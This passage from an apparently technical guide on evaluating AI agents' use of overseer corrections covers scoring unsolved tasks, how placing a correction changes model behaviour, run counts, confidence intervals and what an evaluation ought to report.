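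Each agent leaves 15 of the original tasks unsolved, and the evaluator has three ways to treat them:

- Leave them out. A then averages 0.76 errors per solved task and B 0.67. This does no harm when both agents fail equally often, but otherwise it flatters an agent that fails the hard tasks and so never has their errors counted.
- Count the five errors and stop, as the table does. This understates the cost, because a sixth attempt might also have failed.
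- Add a charge for the work of finishing the task by hand. This is the most realistic option, but somebody has to set the charge.

The penalty for an unsolved task can determine which agent scores better. If the overseer takes over after three attempts, A has made 1.10 errors per task and left 20 tasks unsolved, while B has made 0.97 and left 25. B is still ahead if each task the overseer finishes by hand counts as two errors, but A is ahead if it counts as three.

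Evaluators should also record why each run ended. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a separate model judged three consecutive submissions to be equivalent. Such an ending is evidence that the agent was stuck, whereas running out of tokens shows only that the budget was too small for that agent. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can level off because of a time limit or a cap on turns, even if the agent could have gone further.

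### How to deliver the corrections

Corrections from working overseers are the most realistic, but they are expensive and vary from person to person. Scripted corrections are consistent across agents. With either source, every agent should get equally informative corrections.

Where a correction appears in the conversation also matters. A language model reads a conversation as a sequence of messages, each labeled as coming from the user, the model or a tool. The overseer usually sees a text box, and the software behind it determines where the text goes.

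Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested what difference this makes. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, conversations in which a tool call had just failed. Some failures were temporary, so the model should repeat the call. In others, the error message identified a faulty value that the model should change. There were also failures the model could not fix, such as denied permission, so it should stop and tell the user. The researchers wrote a note describing the failure and its type, and put the identical note in different places. The table shows how often Llama-3.3-70B stopped when it should have.

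| What the model saw | Stopped correctly |
|---|---|
| The tool's error message, with no note | 95% |
| The failed call removed and the note added to the user's earlier request | 2% |
| The failed call kept and the same note in a new user message | 100% |

An evaluator who used only the middle version would have concluded that this model ignores clear instructions to stop, while one who used only the last would have concluded that it always follows them. The researchers also tried stronger wording on a smaller Llama model. "Do not call any tool again" produced no correct stops in 60 conversations when the note was in the earlier message, and 59 when it was in a new message after the failed call.

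The software gave identical output on every rerun, so random variation cannot explain these differences, but they did not generalize. Without the two Llama models that had the stopping problem, the two placements differed by at most 0.2 percentage points on average, and one Qwen model did slightly better with the placement that had failed with the Llamas. Results on histories from real coding sessions were mixed. One larger model acted correctly in 57.8% of cases with the failed call kept and 45.6% with it removed, while the difference for a smaller model could easily have been due to chance. The notes also came from software and were about failed tools, and they were simpler than most corrections an overseer would give.

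An evaluator testing an agent for a particular product should deliver corrections the way the product does. Someone comparing models in general should try at least two forms of delivery and publish the results for each. The "try again" message in the retry baseline has to go in the same place as the corrections. Otherwise the difference between the two conditions could come from either the content of the message or its position.

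The amount of earlier conversation the agent can see needs the same care. Cupiał and colleagues varied it from one to five past turns and found that a longer history helped only for some tasks and models. The script should also include a few wrong corrections and a rule change partway through, so that blind obedience and prior knowledge are not mistaken for learning.

### How a stable result can hide failure

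Repeated evaluations can agree because every action fails. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) saved 12 points at which an agent had failed a task and restarted from each with three recovery actions: retry, verify the work so far, or hand over to a new agent. They measured how often two independent sets of tries led to the same choice of best action. For GPT-5.6 Luna, with one try per action, the choices matched 85.4% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded in only 1.4% of fresh tries.

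The picks agreed because all three actions had failed and so tied for best in both sets. Together, the three models broke the test's protocol in over half of this experiment's 864 runs, so the low success rates are weak evidence of how well these models could recover in another set-up. The measure is still flawed, however. On a set of planning tasks where recovery usually worked, agreement for another model fell from 40.4% to 8.3% as the number of tries per action rose from one to four, while its success rate stayed at about 76%.

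Xu, Yang and colleagues also proved that how good the actions are cannot be worked out from the winners alone. For example, if two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time, the first wins as often as it would if they succeeded 20% and 10% of the time. This is because the second case is the first with successes and failures exchanged and the actions swapped.

Regret measured against the better of the two actions also doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. If the actions' success rates differ by 0.1, an agent that always chose the worse one would have a regret of 0.1 per attempt whether it usually succeeded or nearly always failed. An evaluation should therefore report success rates alongside regret. For tests that compare recovery actions, Xu, Yang and colleagues recommend publishing four numbers: the agreement, the share of comparisons in which everything failed, the success rate of the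 chosen action on fresh tries, and the success rate over all actions.

They found a simpler danger in mismatched records. In a separate archive of 48 test conditions, they shuffled which result belonged to which starting point while keeping each action's totals the same. This typically changed the conclusion for four to six conditions. A path score depends even more on these links, so the evaluator should store the task, attempt, correction and result together.

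### How many runs

The number of runs needed to detect a difference between agents is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator needs to run the whole benchmark about 9 times per agent if the difference is two points and about 36 times if it is one point.

Methods that let an agent improve itself may need more independent runs, because an early lesson can affect everything that follows. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers on such methods. Detecting the median margin, 3.4 points, would take 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on a set of terminal tasks. Detecting a margin of 1.2 points would take 33 and 181 runs, respectively.

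For A and B, 100 tasks are enough for one conclusion and far too few for another. If the results are independent from task to task and between conditions, the 95% intervals are roughly:

| Difference per task | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| B's advantage in regret | 0.08 | −0.42 to 0.58 |
| A's advantage in errors prevented | 0.91 | 0.14 to 1.68 |

The evaluator can conclude that A makes better use of corrections, but not that B makes fewer errors. Detecting B's lead of 0.08 reliably would take about 8,000 tasks. Comparing the agents task by task would usually reduce that number, because a hard task tends to be hard for both. If lessons carry over between tasks, the results are not independent, and the evaluator has to repeat the whole sequence several times, wiping the agent's memory between runs.

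The rate of rare, severe errors is the least certain part of the regret estimate. A made two in 100 tasks, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. That range alone puts A's regret somewhere between about 1.45 and 2.74. B made none, but an agent with a true rate of 3% would still make none in 100 tasks about one time in 20. At that rate, B's regret would be 1.89, higher than the 1.78 measured for A.

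An evaluator can try several losses, comparators and horizons and publish the combination that favours a particular agent, and intervals do not protect against this. To prevent it, an evaluation of correction can fix its analysis plan before collecting data, as Woo and colleagues did, and make its choices on one set of cases and test them on another, as Chatrath and colleagues did with each system's review policy.

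### What to report

A reader who wants to apply a different loss or horizon needs the following:

- **Full curve:** the result after every attempt, with intervals and the number of independent runs.
- **Endpoint:** 85% for both agents, with 15 unsolved tasks each and the reason each run ended.
- **Regret with its comparator:** 1.40 for A and 1.32 for B, against a worker who makes no errors, over five attempts, with a loss of 1 per error. With severe errors at 20, the figures are 1.78 and 1.32.
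- **Retry baseline:** 2.35 and 1.36 errors per task, with the wording and position of the "try again" message.
- **Worst single loss:** 20 and 1.
- **Correction count:** 125 and 117, with the minutes they took, who wrote them and how the agent received them.
- **Relapses:** the number of corrected errors that came back, out of the later tasks in which they could have. The original 100 tasks cannot supply this figure, so the evaluator would need the second batch.
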